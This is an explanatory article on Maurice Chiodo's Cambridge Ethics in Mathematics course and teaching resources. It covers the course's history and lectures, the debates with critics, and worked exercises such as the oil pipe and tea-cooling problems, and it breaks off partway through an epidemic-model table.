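# Maurice Chiodo's ethics teaching for mathematics students

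## How did the Cambridge course begin, and what happens in its lectures?

Maurice Chiodo and his colleagues at the University of Cambridge use the name Ethics in Mathematics for the study of ethical questions that arise in doing, using and teaching mathematics. Law and medicine students normally learn about the ethics of their profession during their training, but mathematics students seldom do. Since 2016, Chiodo has offered mathematics students at Cambridge an optional lecture course on the subject. With Dennis Müller and Rehan Shah, he has also published exercises and projects for lecturers who want to bring ethics into ordinary mathematics courses.

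Chiodo is a research mathematician with two doctorates in the subject. He joined the Cambridge mathematics faculty as a postdoctoral researcher in 2015, taught at King's College from 2019 to 2023, and now works at the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to the survival of humanity.

### From nine minutes to eight lectures

In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, the full notes of his lectures, Chiodo (2026) traces the course back to his time as an undergraduate. He had learned the equation for nuclear diffusion and used it to calculate the smallest radius of a bomb, and he found it strange that no discussion of the consequences followed. The 2008 financial crisis, the 2013 revelations about state surveillance and the rise of the big technology companies added to his unease, because mathematicians had helped build the tools behind all of them.

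In October 2015 Chiodo was giving a third-year course on the theory of computation, and one lecture fell on the day of the faculty's careers event. He finished the mathematics, told the students they were free to leave, and spoke for nine minutes. Nobody left. He said that mathematicians make powerful tools and should think about who they give them to. He also described how employers can press staff to act against their own judgement, and how to answer the argument that if you don't do it, someone else will. The students applauded. Some wrote to say that they had never before heard a member of the faculty seriously discuss ethics, though he had not used the word. The following week colleagues asked him about the "25 minute talk" their students had described. Chiodo suggested a seminar series to the faculty, found almost no interest, and gave the first ethics lecture himself on 22 April 2016.

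From 2016 to 2019, Chiodo developed the content with Piers Bursill-Hall, Cambridge's long-serving lecturer in the history of mathematics. After the first lectures, students founded the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Society (the Society), which hosts the course and invites outside speakers. Müller, who arrived as a mature undergraduate in 2017, began contributing ideas and later became the Society's president.

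The early seminars were looser than the later course. The Society's *Ethics in Mathematics Seminars, Michaelmas 2016* (2016) announced eight sessions for Michaelmas, Cambridge's autumn term, with titles such as "The allure of mathematics". They were meant to build awareness of ethical issues, then the motivation to weigh them, then the conviction to stand firm under pressure. Two sessions in March 2018 took place in pubs, according to the events archive of the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Society (2025). That summer Chiodo, Bursill-Hall and Müller took on nine students to find more case studies, and the course reached the form it has kept since. The Ethics in Mathematics Project (the Project), the academic group led by Chiodo that produces papers and teaching materials, also dates from 2018. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall (2019), in *The Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Project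 launch*, say a university fund for innovation in teaching got the Project started.

### A course outside the degree

The Cambridge faculty has long offered optional courses without exams, for instance in the history of mathematics, so students were familiar with the format. This course is unusual because a student society runs it. The faculty and its teaching board therefore have no say in the content, and in return the course doesn't count towards any degree. There is no homework or fee, the reading list is voluntary, and anyone may come, though most who do are undergraduates or master's students in mathematics. This arrangement left Chiodo free to decide what to teach, but it also means that he reaches only students willing to spend a couple of hours a week on a course without credit.

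The course has eight lectures, to fit an eight-week term. The Society's *Introduction to Ethics in Mathematics* (2025) describes a version with a lecture in the first hour and discussion in the second, separated by a five-minute break. Chiodo puts the lecture at 60 to 90 minutes and the whole session at about two hours, which makes roughly 16 hours over eight sessions. In *Teaching Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo and Bursill-Hall (2019) give a total of 20 contact hours, counting lectures, interactive exercises and discussions. Neither text explains the difference of about four hours, but discussions that ran over could explain it.

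The Society's entries in the university's talks listing show the eight sessions every autumn from 2018 to 2025, online in 2020 and 2021. It is unclear whether they ran in autumn 2026. Chiodo describes the course as ongoing in his notes dated 7 October 2026, but the list of terms there stops at 2025.

### "There exists" before "for all"

Chiodo divides the lectures into four parts and explains their order in the language of logic. Lecture 1 shows that mathematicians can learn ethics in mathematics. Lectures 2 to 4 show that ethical issues exist in mathematics, which requires only examples. Lectures 5 to 7 argue that all mathematics raises such issues. Examples alone cannot prove this, so these lectures look for the causes. Lecture 8 is about action.

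Unlike a philosopher, who might well start with the general argument, Chiodo holds it back because he thinks some students would struggle if they met it first. He wants to give them time to cope with learning that their favourite subject can do harm. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall also say that most of the audience arrives without accepting that mathematics has any ethical issues, and that a lecturer who opens with general philosophy can lose them. A single case isn't enough either, since students may dismiss it as a one-off.

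Chiodo opens the first lecture by asking students what "Ethics in Mathematics" means to them. He tells them there are no wrong answers and writes their replies on the board. Typical replies are "Nothing" and "Mathematics can't hurt anyone". The class then works through two problems. The first is to find the best route for a pipe from an oil rig to a refinery on the shore. Students tend to ask for the missing distances and costs but seldom ask about the surroundings. The second uses a model of an epidemic that has an awkward implication for a drug that makes the disease less deadly. Students have to say what they would advise as a mathematician, as the parent of a patient, and as head of the National Health Service.

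Chiodo then asks the opening question again, about 20 minutes after the first time, and writes the new answers next to the old ones. This time he hears "Quantification is hard", "What is the right question to be answering?" and suggestions to consult the people affected. Chiodo takes the change to show that students given well-chosen problems and questions can teach themselves the basics without any philosophical theory. The exercise is a neat demonstration for the people in the room but weaker as evidence, because the lecturer has spent those 20 minutes steering them towards the second set of answers, and people may not do at work what they say in a lecture room.

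At the end of the lecture, Chiodo responds to an excuse he has often heard, that managers can take care of the ethics. He asks students to imagine a "magic manager" who understands both the mathematics and its effects on society. Even this manager would not have time to check everything a team of mathematicians produces.

### The cases: prison, care homes and sentencing scores

Lecture 2 opens with a list of people from mathematical backgrounds who ended up in court over their work in finance. One is Ke Xu, who finished in the top three of his year at Cambridge and later went to prison in a case about his employer's trading code. Chiodo wants the list to give students a sharp shock. This is in slight tension with his and Bursill-Hall's advice not to use the course as a platform for criticising others, because such criticism puts students on the defensive.

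The rest of the lecture is about models that people built in good faith. In early 2020, British modellers believed that closing care homes to visitors would protect the residents from COVID-19. They left out the agency staff, who worked in several homes and carried the virus between them. When an interviewer asked Ian Hall, one of the modellers, why they had thought the homes were shielded, he said, "That's a good question. We never checked." Between 2 March and 12 June 2020, 66,112 care home residents died in England and Wales, and 19,394 of those deaths were officially attributed to COVID-19.

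Chiodo ends by distinguishing two uses of a model. A hospital will divide its money among the wards whether or not anyone models the decision, so a model may well improve matters. A university that brings students back to campus in a pandemic does so because a model has made it look safe, so a bad model can create a danger that would not otherwise have existed. The common defence that modelling is always better than not modelling therefore mostly holds for the hospital, but not for the university.

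Lecture 3 covers cryptography and surveillance. It sorts privacy violations into deliberate, indirect and careless ones, and Chiodo suggests that students say "people's personal information" instead of "data".

In lecture 4, on algorithms and AI, students in groups of about five get five minutes to design an *impartial* algorithm that checks essays for plagiarism, and each group gets a minute to present it. They propose, for example, searching for matching strings of some fixed length, or running the text through Google. Chiodo then asks whose definition of plagiarism they are using, why a match of 20 characters should be the right length, and what happens if a cheat knows how the algorithm works. A cheat who knows the length can break up every copied passage just before it reaches the limit, or can translate from another language, though students usually say at first that knowing the algorithm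 makes no difference.

He then turns to algorithms with more at stake. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants in the United States on how likely they are to reoffend. Its makers intended it to help decide who should get probation or treatment, but judges came to use it in sentencing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County in Florida and found that they predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0% of black defendants. ProPublica called the program biased, which Northpointe, the company behind it, disputed.

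Chiodo tells the class about three mathematical definitions of fairness for an algorithm that scores people's risk of reoffending. Demographic parity requires that each group receive high scores equally often. Equalised odds requires equal error rates across groups, and predictive parity requires that a high score carry the same chance of reoffending in every group. If the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, no algorithm can satisfy all three. Somebody has to choose between them, and mathematics does not settle the choice. A company could pick the definition that suits it and tell a court that it has a mathematical proof of fairness, and Chiodo asks students how a judge is supposed to weigh that claim.

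He closes by asking whether the plagiarism checkers were impartial after all. No student has ever said yes, though that would be hard to do just after a lecture on the myth of impartiality.

### The causes: law, habits and a trick with pens

In 2016 and 2017 Chiodo asked students who should be held responsible if a self-driving car killed someone. The question was hypothetical until March 2018, when an Uber test car in the United States hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road away from a pedestrian crossing. Lecture 5 goes through the timing. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the human driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had allegedly been watching a phone. The courts held the driver responsible and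 not Uber. Chiodo separates criminal, civil and moral accountability, and asks whether the outcome punished everyone who had contributed and whether it will deter the next company. In some years a legal scholar has also come to the lecture, and answered "it depends" to almost every question.

Lecture 6 covers the habits that mathematical training leaves behind, and it starts by returning to the oil pipe task. One year, on hearing about coral reefs and protected shores, a student objected that "then this is not a mathematics problem". The task was to plan a pipe, and nobody had said it was a mathematics problem.

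Lecture 7 is about psychology at work, and it opens with what is probably the most memorable activity in the course. Three volunteers each take a pen. The first may pick from one black pen, the second from two black pens, and the third from a blue pen and a red pen. The class debates and votes on which volunteers had a choice. Most say that the first had none and the third had some, and they split about evenly over the second. The volunteers then write their initials in large letters on paper, and all the initials come out black because Chiodo has swapped the cartridges. In all the years he has run the activity, no student has asked to test the pens.

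He uses the trick to separate four situations: no choice, a choice between identical things (numerical), a choice between slightly different things (distinguishable), and a choice that leads to different outcomes (meaningful). The third volunteer had a distinguishable choice that was not meaningful. He gives a hypothetical workplace example in which a mathematician refuses to build tools for spying on journalists, and the employer offers a project on suspected tax evaders instead. The mathematician accepts with a clear conscience, and the employer copies the finished tool to the first project. The example fits the purpose of these lectures, which is to explain how people who mean no harm, and may even have refused to do it, end up contributing to it.

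### Why no ethical theory, and why mathematicians should teach

Students at the early seminars used to say that they understood the point and now wanted to know what to do. In 2016 Chiodo knew of no guidance written for mathematical work. Lecture 8 presents what he and his colleagues have written since: a scale of levels of ethical engagement, an argument that a Hippocratic oath for mathematicians would not be enough, a triangle of concerns for placing different points of view, and a manifesto that covers a project from start to finish.

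None of these teaches students what is right. The Society's 2025 syllabus excludes "axioms of ethics or an algorithm for ethical decision-making". Chiodo's reason is that his students are beginners. A little calculus is useful to doctors, he says, but nobody would start them on integrals in several dimensions, and starting mathematicians on advanced ethics might put them off in the same way. Another reason is political. Students sometimes ask "Whose ethics?", and Chiodo and Bursill-Hall answer "Yours!", because a lecturer who dictates conclusions risks alienating people who have no interest in a political agenda but care about not hurting anyone.

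The approach can teach students to see that a sentencing score involves a choice between different people's interests, but it gives them no method for making that choice. Chiodo has noticed that some students already take it for granted that the right action is the one with the best total outcome. He briefly mentions alternatives to this view during the oil pipe problem and recommends some reading.

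Chiodo and Bursill-Hall recommend consulting philosophers and lawyers but advise against having a philosopher teach the course, because most of their students do not take to the language of philosophy and need to hear about the problems of their own profession from someone who speaks as they do. They add that lecturers in linear algebra need not be experts in algebra, and that a mathematician probably knows more about ethics in mathematics than the students do. The comparison is weak because a lecturer in linear algebra has at least studied the subject, whereas they warn in the same article that teaching assistants in mathematics have probably had little training in ethical awareness.

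### The ten pillars and the Canterbury buses

Students who want to go further can take an advanced course in Lent term, from January to March, which ran in 2024 and 2025. The Society's *Responsible Development of Mathematical Works* (2025) describes it as ten small-group discussions. The course covers how one might do mathematical work responsibly, without first making the case for caring about ethics. Its text is the manifesto by Chiodo and Müller, which breaks a piece of work into ten stages, the "ten pillars", each with questions to ask. Students read one two-page pillar before each session.

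In 2023/24 the group applied the pillars to an imaginary commission to build an AI system that would plan bus routes and timetables for a smallish city like Canterbury. *Our Experience and Learnings from the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Course*, by two participants, Yasmine and Siewert, describes the exercise. Both are sympathetic to the course and have since written a paper with Chiodo, but their account is detailed. Students of mathematics, policy, law and philosophy spent over 15 hours on the exercise.

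The first pillar, *deciding whether to begin*, was unfamiliar to the mathematicians, who had wanted to start solving. They first had to ask whether a new system would address anything the people of Canterbury cared about, whom it might harm, and whether mathematics was the right way to improve the buses at all. Under *diversity and perspectives*, they recognised that nobody in the room had planned a city, driven a bus, or caught one with impaired sight, and they worked out how to reach people who had. *Handling data and information* and *data manipulation and inference*, which had sounded technical, soon led them to ask whether they could legally use the data, whether it matched the city they were planning for, and whether someone could use it to keep certain people off the buses.

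Up to this point the group had done almost no mathematics. Yasmine and Siewert suspect that people undervalue such discussions partly because the discussions take a lot of time and can look like "not work". The seminar had no client or deadline, so there was time for them. A company might allow less time, and the exercise could not test that.

The mathematics itself starts with the fifth pillar, *the mathematisation of the problem*, which means deciding what to measure, what to optimise and what to leave out. The students asked which of their assumptions they could justify, what to do about things that are hard to express in a formula, and what the system would cost to run and maintain. Under *Communicating and documenting your work*, they then considered how well they would record the reasons for their decisions as well as the mathematics.

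The next three pillars cover problems that recur in all mathematical development. For *falsifiability and feedback loops*, the students asked what would count as a failure of the timetable, and whether anyone could check that it was better than the old one. They also saw that new routes change where people travel, which changes the data used to plan the routes. For *explainable and safe mathematics*, they asked how to justify a changed route to residents and how to monitor the system for problems. For *mathematical artefacts have politics*, they asked which groups the new timetable would harm politically, and how that could lead to the developers losing their jobs.

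The tenth pillar, *emergency response strategies*, covers what could go wrong and who will do what when it does. According to Yasmine and Siewert, mathematicians typically respond, "I can prove that nothing will go wrong". The group planned for failure anyway, with responses that need no mathematics and safeguards for the people who depend on the buses.

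## Why does Chiodo want ethics inside ordinary mathematics courses?

The students who planned the Canterbury buses had all chosen to be there. Chiodo also wants to reach students who would never choose a course on ethics, by putting ethical questions in the exercise sheets of ordinary courses. These are the regular problem sets that students solve after lectures and then discuss with a tutor. He and several co-authors have built the case for this in three steps since 2018, arguing that mathematicians need training in ethics, that ethical issues arise in all mathematics, and that a separate course cannot provide the training by itself.

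### Why mathematicians need it

Chiodo and Bursill-Hall give two historical reasons why mathematics, unlike law, medicine and the physical sciences, does not teach students the ethics of their own work. First, until the middle of the twentieth century, most people who studied mathematics at a Western university also had a solid training in philosophy. Second, other people usually applied the theorems that mathematicians proved, often decades or centuries later, so mathematicians had little reason to feel responsible. Today new mathematics can be in commercial use in finance, surveillance or data analysis within months or even weeks.

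Chiodo and Bursill-Hall conclude that mathematicians are now, for the first time, uniquely responsible for the immediate social effects of their work. This goes too far. During the Second World War, a calculation with the neutron diffusion equation showed that enough uranium for an atomic bomb could be obtained. Müller and Chiodo (2023) write in *Mathematical Artifacts Have Politics* that this knowledge was enough to shift the war effort before anyone had built anything like a bomb. The narrower claim that far more mathematics now goes quickly into use is easier to believe, though Chiodo and Bursill-Hall give no figures for it.

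Another reason is that mathematicians have to explain what mathematical tools mean and how far to trust them before anyone else can regulate them. In *Mathematicians and Ethical Engagement* (2018), Chiodo and Müller point out that judges struggle to understand sentencing algorithms and politicians struggle to understand what surveillance agencies can do. Chiodo and Müller add that even researchers who think their work has no ethical implications should ask what their students do after graduation. This is probably the best reason for teaching ethics in a mathematics degree, because it holds whether or not mathematics is neutral.

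Others besides Chiodo's group ask mathematicians to think about the consequences of their work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) calls on them to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research as well as they can, and to withdraw from harmful work if necessary. Mathematicians will find this evaluation hard if they have never practised it.

### From some mathematics to all of it

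Students notice that cases like the care homes and the sentencing scores don't prove anything about the rest of mathematics. They regularly tell Chiodo and Bursill-Hall that mathematicians do unethical things in a few known places, and that anyone who avoids those places is safe.

Chiodo gives four general reasons. Regulation is weak, so nobody else is sure to catch a harmful piece of work. Mathematical training encourages students to strip away the non-mathematical parts of a problem, which may include the people it affects. Some people deliberately exploit mathematicians who would rather not think about consequences. Finally, somebody with an interest in the work pays for it, however pure it is, so mathematicians should ask who is paying them, why, and how the payer will use them and their work.

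Weak regulation, narrow training and exploitative employers all make harm more likely and harder to notice, but they are not evidence that an algebra theorem with no known use raises ethical issues. Chiodo and Clifton (2019), in *The Importance of Ethics in Mathematics*, trace the ethical issues to the usefulness of mathematics, so their argument doesn't cover such a theorem either. The question about pay does apply to pure mathematicians, but it applies equally to historians and musicians, and it doesn't apply to someone who solves tiling puzzles at home for fun.

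Müller and Chiodo try to close the gap with an argument about artefacts, meaning things that people or machines make. It extends a well-known essay by Langdon Winner, who argued that technical artefacts have politics. The argument runs as follows:

1. Politics is any action that involves or affects someone, directly or indirectly, including their values, norms, wishes or desires.
2. Everything that a human or a machine does is political in this sense.
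3. Doing mathematics involves choices, even where each line of a proof follows from the one before, and these choices reflect somebody's wishes or norms.
4. Every product of mathematical work therefore has politics.

They accept that this includes "2+3=5". Whoever writes it down has used one notation and one system of counting out of many, and has chosen to write a true equation. So the equation isn't neutral, they say, although that doesn't make it good or bad.

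The conclusion follows, but the second premise already contains nearly all of it. If everything anyone does is political, then so is writing a shopping list, and the argument doesn't show anything special about mathematics. Müller and Chiodo take the premises as given from critical theory, a tradition in philosophy that studies power in society. They defend this by saying that without such premises there would be moral vacuums, in which people could do harm without anyone judging it. But people can judge harmful acts without calling every act political. Müller and Chiodo describe their thesis as "extremely benign and radical", but their argument supports only a benign version of it.

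A year later they gave a more modest and more useful answer. In the 1990s the mathematician Reuben Hersh had called research in mathematics "almost devoid of ethical content". Chiodo and Müller (2024), in *A Field Guide to Ethics in Mathematics*, disagree and list questions for pure mathematicians. They ask whether a proof is written so that others can follow it or blurs a step to hide a problem, whether a mathematician's teaching shuts people out, whether somebody could use a result to do harm, and whether mathematicians are prepared to treat an AI as an author and to trust it. These are real ethical questions, though many of them concern honesty and fairness among colleagues more than harm to the public. Chiodo and Müller concede that many of the issues could also arise in engineering or any other job, but reply that this means they arise for mathematicians too.

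The reply is fair, and it is enough to support embedded ethics, the teaching of ethics inside a subject's ordinary courses. A lecturer needs one or two good questions connected with the course, not proof that every theorem in it raises an issue. Müller and Chiodo list 19 uses and effects of mathematics, from prediction and optimisation to punishment and fun, and say that any area of mathematics connects to at least one of them, a claim lecturers can check for their own courses.

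### Why a separate course is not enough

Chiodo and Bursill-Hall propose a three-part programme: a lecture course on ethics, exercises with an ethical side in other mathematics courses, and colleagues who let students see that ethics matters. They think the exercises could have at least as much effect as the lectures.

One reason is that Chiodo and Bursill-Hall think ethical reasoning needs the same kind of practice as mathematics. Students spend many hours on problems after each lecture, because nobody learns to prove theorems by watching someone else do it. A student who hears about the care homes in the autumn and then spends the rest of the year on problems with no people in them gets very little practice in ethical reasoning.

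If mathematical training encourages students to strip away context, much of that training happens on exercise sheets, through what the exercises leave out. Students who meet the oil pipe problem and ask only for distances and costs are presumably doing what has worked on every similar problem. One such exercise does no harm, but after several years of them, students can easily come to assume that the context never matters.

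Chiodo and Bursill-Hall want students to come across ethical questions in the middle of ordinary work, so that such questions seem normal. A special sheet of ethics problems would give students practice, but they object that it would still keep ethics separate from that work. Müller and Chiodo add that a code of conduct or an oath could not serve the same purpose, because mathematicians have no system or training to help them keep it.

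Chiodo and Bursill-Hall say that adding an ethics problem or two to some exercise sheets would take minimal effort from their colleagues. This is optimistic, because individual lecturers have to agree and someone has to coordinate them. A student society can host lectures without asking the faculty, but it cannot change the faculty's exercise sheets. Müller and Chiodo expect students to see a wide range of issues automatically if each lecturer covers his or her own course, but ten lecturers could all set a question about privacy. Harvard's programme for embedding ethics in computer science, which Müller and Chiodo recommend as a resource, runs a seminar where lecturers learn to set ethics problems.

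Colleagues matter because one remark from them can undo an exercise. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall give the example "Oh, don't worry about question 4; it's one of those ethics questions," and want heads of department to discourage such remarks. David Pritchard, a mathematician at the University of Strathclyde who began leading workshops on professional issues for research students in 2015, worries about too much official support as well as too little. In *Mathematics and Ethics*, Pritchard (2026) warns that institutions can turn ethics into one more compliance requirement, alongside cyber-security training and branding rules for PowerPoint slides.

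### The four levels, and a mathematician at level 0

In a 2018 paper, *Four Levels of Ethical Engagement*, Chiodo and Bursill-Hall sorted mathematicians' attitudes to ethics into five levels, numbered 0 to 4. Mathematicians at level 0 think that there is no ethics in mathematics, or that the consequences are not their responsibility. At level 1 they realise that any mathematical work can raise ethical issues, and they adjust their own work, for instance by considering the environment as well as time and money when they plan a construction project. At level 2 they speak to other mathematicians about these issues. At level 3 they take a seat "at the tables of power", where they must learn to work with politicians and managers and tell them what the mathematics cannot do.

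At level 4, mathematicians look for bad mathematics by others and call it out, even in organisations they have nothing to do with. The mathematics may be wrong, like the statistics in the British trial of Sally Clark, which the Royal Statistical Society publicly criticised. Or it may be sound, but people give it too much authority or use it to harm and exploit others. In *Mathematicians and Ethical Engagement*, Chiodo and Müller admit that the levels are artificial and simplistic, and say that not every mathematician will face problems at all of them.

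Roman Kossak, a retired logician, writes in *Is There Ethics in Mathematics?* (2025) that he read the 2018 paper and found himself at level 0. He studied in Warsaw in the 1970s and later worked at the City University of New York. He cares about ethical conduct and is happy to discuss it, but he doesn't believe that mathematics has inherent issues that general ethics would not cover.

He also objects to the paper's description of mathematicians as shy of publicity, uncomfortable in committees and badly prepared for public argument, which he calls "cartoonish and false". The mathematics department he knew in Warsaw was a centre of opposition to the communist government. Janusz Onyszkiewicz, who taught him model theory, was interned for a year after martial law was declared in 1981, and later became spokesman for the Solidarity trade union and twice minister of defence. Andrzej Zarach, who taught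 him set theory, once gave a graduate course in Wrocław that every student dropped except a well-known police informant, whom Zarach went on teaching until the end of the semester.

Both sides are generalising from the mathematicians they know. Kossak's stories show that mathematicians can be brave and politically active, which is not the same as thinking about the consequences of their mathematics. One of his examples comes close to that, and it supports Chiodo and Bursill-Hall. In 1971 a group of logicians, including Onyszkiewicz, organised a conference in Denmark in opposition to one in Cambridge that had NATO funding. They were asking who was paying for mathematics and why, and Chiodo and Bursill-Hall think ethical self-examination begins with these questions.

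Kossak's doubts about teaching are harder to answer. He thinks that people learn to act ethically from role models, not from courses, and mentions the philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose learning did not stop him from joining the Nazi party. If he is right, his objection applies more to a lecture course than to embedded exercises, because embedded exercises let students see their own lecturers and tutors take ethical questions seriously. Kossak also asks what happens at the tables of power when each side brings its own mathematician. He would put more effort into general mathematics education, because mathematicians can explain only so much to people who know very little mathematics.

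The central disagreement is smaller than the scale suggests. Kossak accepts that ethics applies to mathematicians and denies only that mathematics needs an ethics of its own, and Chiodo and Müller have since conceded that many of the issues are general. *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, Müller and Shah, 2023) warns students who choose their own essay topic that they may easily wander into computer science, engineering or physics. In his notes of October 2026, Chiodo still describes level 0 as the belief that there is no ethics in mathematics, which doesn't fit Kossak very well.

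Pritchard, who cites both the 2018 paper and Kossak, warns against a "deficit model", the idea that mathematicians would rise to a higher level if they knew more history, sociology or philosophy. He thinks that grading colleagues' ethical engagement does not lead to progress. The levels may help a lecturer decide what students should practise, but it is undiplomatic to apply them to colleagues whose exercise sheets one hopes to change.

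Kossak had become curious about the Cambridge project through remarks in a 2025 essay by Alexandre Borovik, a retired University of Manchester mathematician. Borovik is certain that mathematics raises moral issues. His later essay *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics* (2026), which he calls a manifesto, sets out the main ones and the existential choices that a mathematician may face. He writes that mathematics "was born as a weapon of subjugation and tyrannic control", a line that Keith Devlin quotes in a column with the same title. The origins of arithmetic are weak evidence about whether a theorem is neutral today, but Devlin's own career is a more recent example. In that column, he recalls working on intelligence analysis for the US National Security Agency and then on video from drone flights for the US Navy. The mathematics was essentially the same, but the second project made him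 stop and think, because he would be working on weapons of war. A student could learn all of that mathematics without meeting the question that troubled him. Kossak could reply that the question belongs to the general ethics of war.

### Objections from colleagues

Chiodo and Bursill-Hall report that one colleague may say mathematics has no ethics to teach, while another finds the ethics too obvious to need teaching. They take most seriously the objection that a mathematics department shouldn't teach something so imprecise, where everything is a matter of opinion. They answer that medical ethics isn't medicine either, but it makes doctors better. They add that mathematicians rely on opinion all the time, when they call a proof elegant, give partial marks or referee a paper.

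Another objection is lack of time, since departments already struggle to fit in all the mathematics they would like to teach. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall reply that the aim is to produce the best mathematicians possible, which isn't the same as teaching the most theorems. They suggest beginning with one or two lunchtime seminars. They also appeal to self-interest. A major British research funder requires ethics training in the doctoral centres it pays for, and some of their students said that large technology companies were impressed to hear about the course. Embedded exercises take almost no lecture time, but each ethical problem either makes the students' problem sheet longer or replaces another problem.

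In 2019, the answer to "Whose ethics?" was "Yours!". In the *Field Guide*, Chiodo and Müller add that mathematicians can start work on an ethical problem before settling whose ethics to use. Researchers often study an object before they find the right definition, and ethics can work in the same way. Chiodo and Müller also compare ethical positions to axioms. People who judge actions by their results and people who follow universal rules have different starting points, but both can reason carefully from there. The comparison has a limit, because mathematicians who prefer different axioms can each publish their theorems, but those who disagree about a sentencing score still have to give the court one number.

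Other colleagues fear political teaching. In Pritchard's experience, this fear often comes from a worry that somebody will override the discipline's own values, and is particularly strong among mathematicians who have lived under totalitarian regimes. Letting students draw their own conclusions may help. The title *Mathematical Artifacts Have Politics* is unlikely to reassure these colleagues, though Müller and Chiodo insist that the paper's thesis doesn't tell anyone what to believe or how to act.

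A course can leave conclusions open in particular cases, such as the choice between definitions of fairness, but this one treats the disputed claim that mathematics is not neutral as settled. The scale puts people who reject that claim at the bottom. Level 4 involves calling out work that exploits others, which requires a view on what exploitation is. In the *Field Guide*, Chiodo and Müller look forward to mathematical tools that combat discrimination and oppression, an aim that many people share but is plainly political. So "Yours!" is not quite the right answer for a student who agrees with Kossak.

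It is reasonable for the course to take the position that mathematics raises ethical questions, just as medical ethics courses do for medicine. It would be more candid, though, to tell students that the course argues for this general conclusion and leaves the particular ones to them. An exercise on an ordinary problem sheet avoids much of the difficulty, because any lecturer, including Kossak, can ask whom a model leaves out without first persuading students that "2+3=5" is political.

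## What do the published exercises and projects ask students to do?

The Teaching Resources by Chiodo, Müller and Shah have 14 chapters of exercises, from calculus to numerical methods, mostly for first- and second-year students. Three chapters of projects and a reading list follow. Most exercises have solutions, with comments on what students should learn from them. The licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, lets anyone copy and adapt the material if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms.

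The collection first appeared online in October 2023. On slides from the following month (Topos Institute, 2023), Chiodo lists Müller as his only co-author, so Shah probably joined for the February 2025 revision. The three have also prepared a book, *Embedding Ethics and Sustainability in Mathematics Teaching*, which adds sustainability and ideas for a separate lecture course and will be free to read online. It doesn't seem to be out yet. In March 2026 Open Book Publishers listed it as forthcoming, and in July Queen Mary University of London (QMUL), where Shah teaches, still described it as "coming soon" on the project page *Embedding ethics and sustainability in mathematics courses*. In his notes of October 2026, Chiodo refers readers to the Teaching Resources.

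### How to build an exercise

Müller and Chiodo design an exercise by combining a level of ethical engagement, one or more of the ten pillars, and a political dimension from their list of the uses and effects of mathematics. They often start from a standard problem and change it.

One such problem came from Cambridge's first-year course on differential equations. A detective finds a cup of tea at a crime scene at 5 pm and measures its temperature at 40°C. By 5:30 it has dropped to 30°C. Students have to work out when the tea was made. If the room is at 20°C, the tea went from 20 degrees above room temperature to 10 degrees above it in half an hour, so the difference halves every half-hour. Boiling water starts 80 degrees above room temperature and takes an hour to cool to 20 degrees above it, so the tea was made at 4 pm.

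In the new version, the police bring these measurements to the student, who first has to say what else a mathematician would need to know. The police have no more information and ask for an estimate that assumes a constant 20°C. Müller and Chiodo list the exercise's political dimension as judgement, prediction and punishment, and its level as 1, which means realising that there are ethical issues. They list its pillars as *deciding whether to begin* and communication.

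The assumed room temperature of 20°C could decide whether an alibi holds, because the same measurements put the tea at about 3:48 in a room at 15°C and at about 4:16 in a room at 25°C. The published comments also point out that the police chose the 20°C figure and may want a conviction, so a mathematician should tell the court where it came from. The comments wrongly suggest that the room might have been above 30°C, since tea can't cool to 30°C in a room that is warmer than that.

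The labels on the exercises in the Teaching Resources give the topic, the year of study and the pillars, but not the level or the political dimension. Lecturers have to work those out from the comments.

### The oil pipe

The pipe problem from Chiodo's first lecture goes back to Bonnie Shulman's *Is There Enough Poison Gas to Kill the City?* (2002). Shulman, a mathematician at Bates College in Maine, found it in a standard calculus textbook, noticed that students had to minimise only the cost, and asked what else one might want to optimise.

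An oil platform stands at a distance D1 from a straight coast. The refinery is on the coast, at a distance D2 from the point nearest the platform. Each kilometre of pipe costs c1 under water and c2 on land. The pipe runs diagonally to the shore and then follows it for a distance x to the refinery, so the total cost is

C(x) = c2·x + c1·√(D1² + (D2 − x)²)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the underwater part should meet the shore at an angle whose cosine is c2/c1. With D1 = 10, D2 = 20, c1 = 5 and c2 = 2, the cheapest pipe runs about 15.64 along the shore and costs about 85.8. Crossing straight to the nearest point on the coast and then following the shore costs 90, and going underwater all the way to the refinery costs about 112.

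Students can go wrong here even if they care only about cost. In Shulman's textbook problem, the platform is 13 km out, the refinery is 10 km along the coast, and the pipe costs $90,000 per km under water and $60,000 on land. The formula gives a shore section of about −1.6 km, but the cheapest pipe runs straight to the refinery under water.

The cost function has no term for a coral reef, a school in the way, or the damage from a leak. It also leaves out repairs, which are harder under water, and the option of building an offshore wind farm instead.

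The calculation is more useful to the ethical discussion than the published comments suggest. In the example where the cheapest route costs 85.8 units, the direct crossing costs about 4.2 units more, an increase of less than 5%. If a reef lies on the diagonal and not on the direct crossing, those 4.2 units are the cost of sparing it. People would find it easier to argue about whether the reef is worth that than to argue about a bare list of concerns.

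One version of the pipeline question in the Teaching Resources asks how to build the pipeline. Another asks for x first and for other factors afterwards, so students can treat it as an ordinary calculus question with an extra part at the end. In the talk *Beyond the Formula*, Shah starts with the open wording of the first version, but moves the refinery inland.

### The drug that shrinks a population

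The epidemic problem from the same lecture has more mathematics in it. U stands for the uninfected population and I for the infected:

dU/dt = U(1 − U − I) − βUI

dI/dt = I(1 − U − I) + βUI − δI

The first term in each line covers births and ordinary deaths, which would bring a healthy population to a size of 1 and keep it there. The term βUI represents people moving from the uninfected group to the infected one, and δI represents deaths from the disease. Students set the infection rate β to 3/4 and find where the population settles for three values of the death rate δ. The last column, deaths from the disease per unit of time, is calculated from the others.

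| Death rate | Uninfected | Infected | Total population | Deaths from the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.16 |
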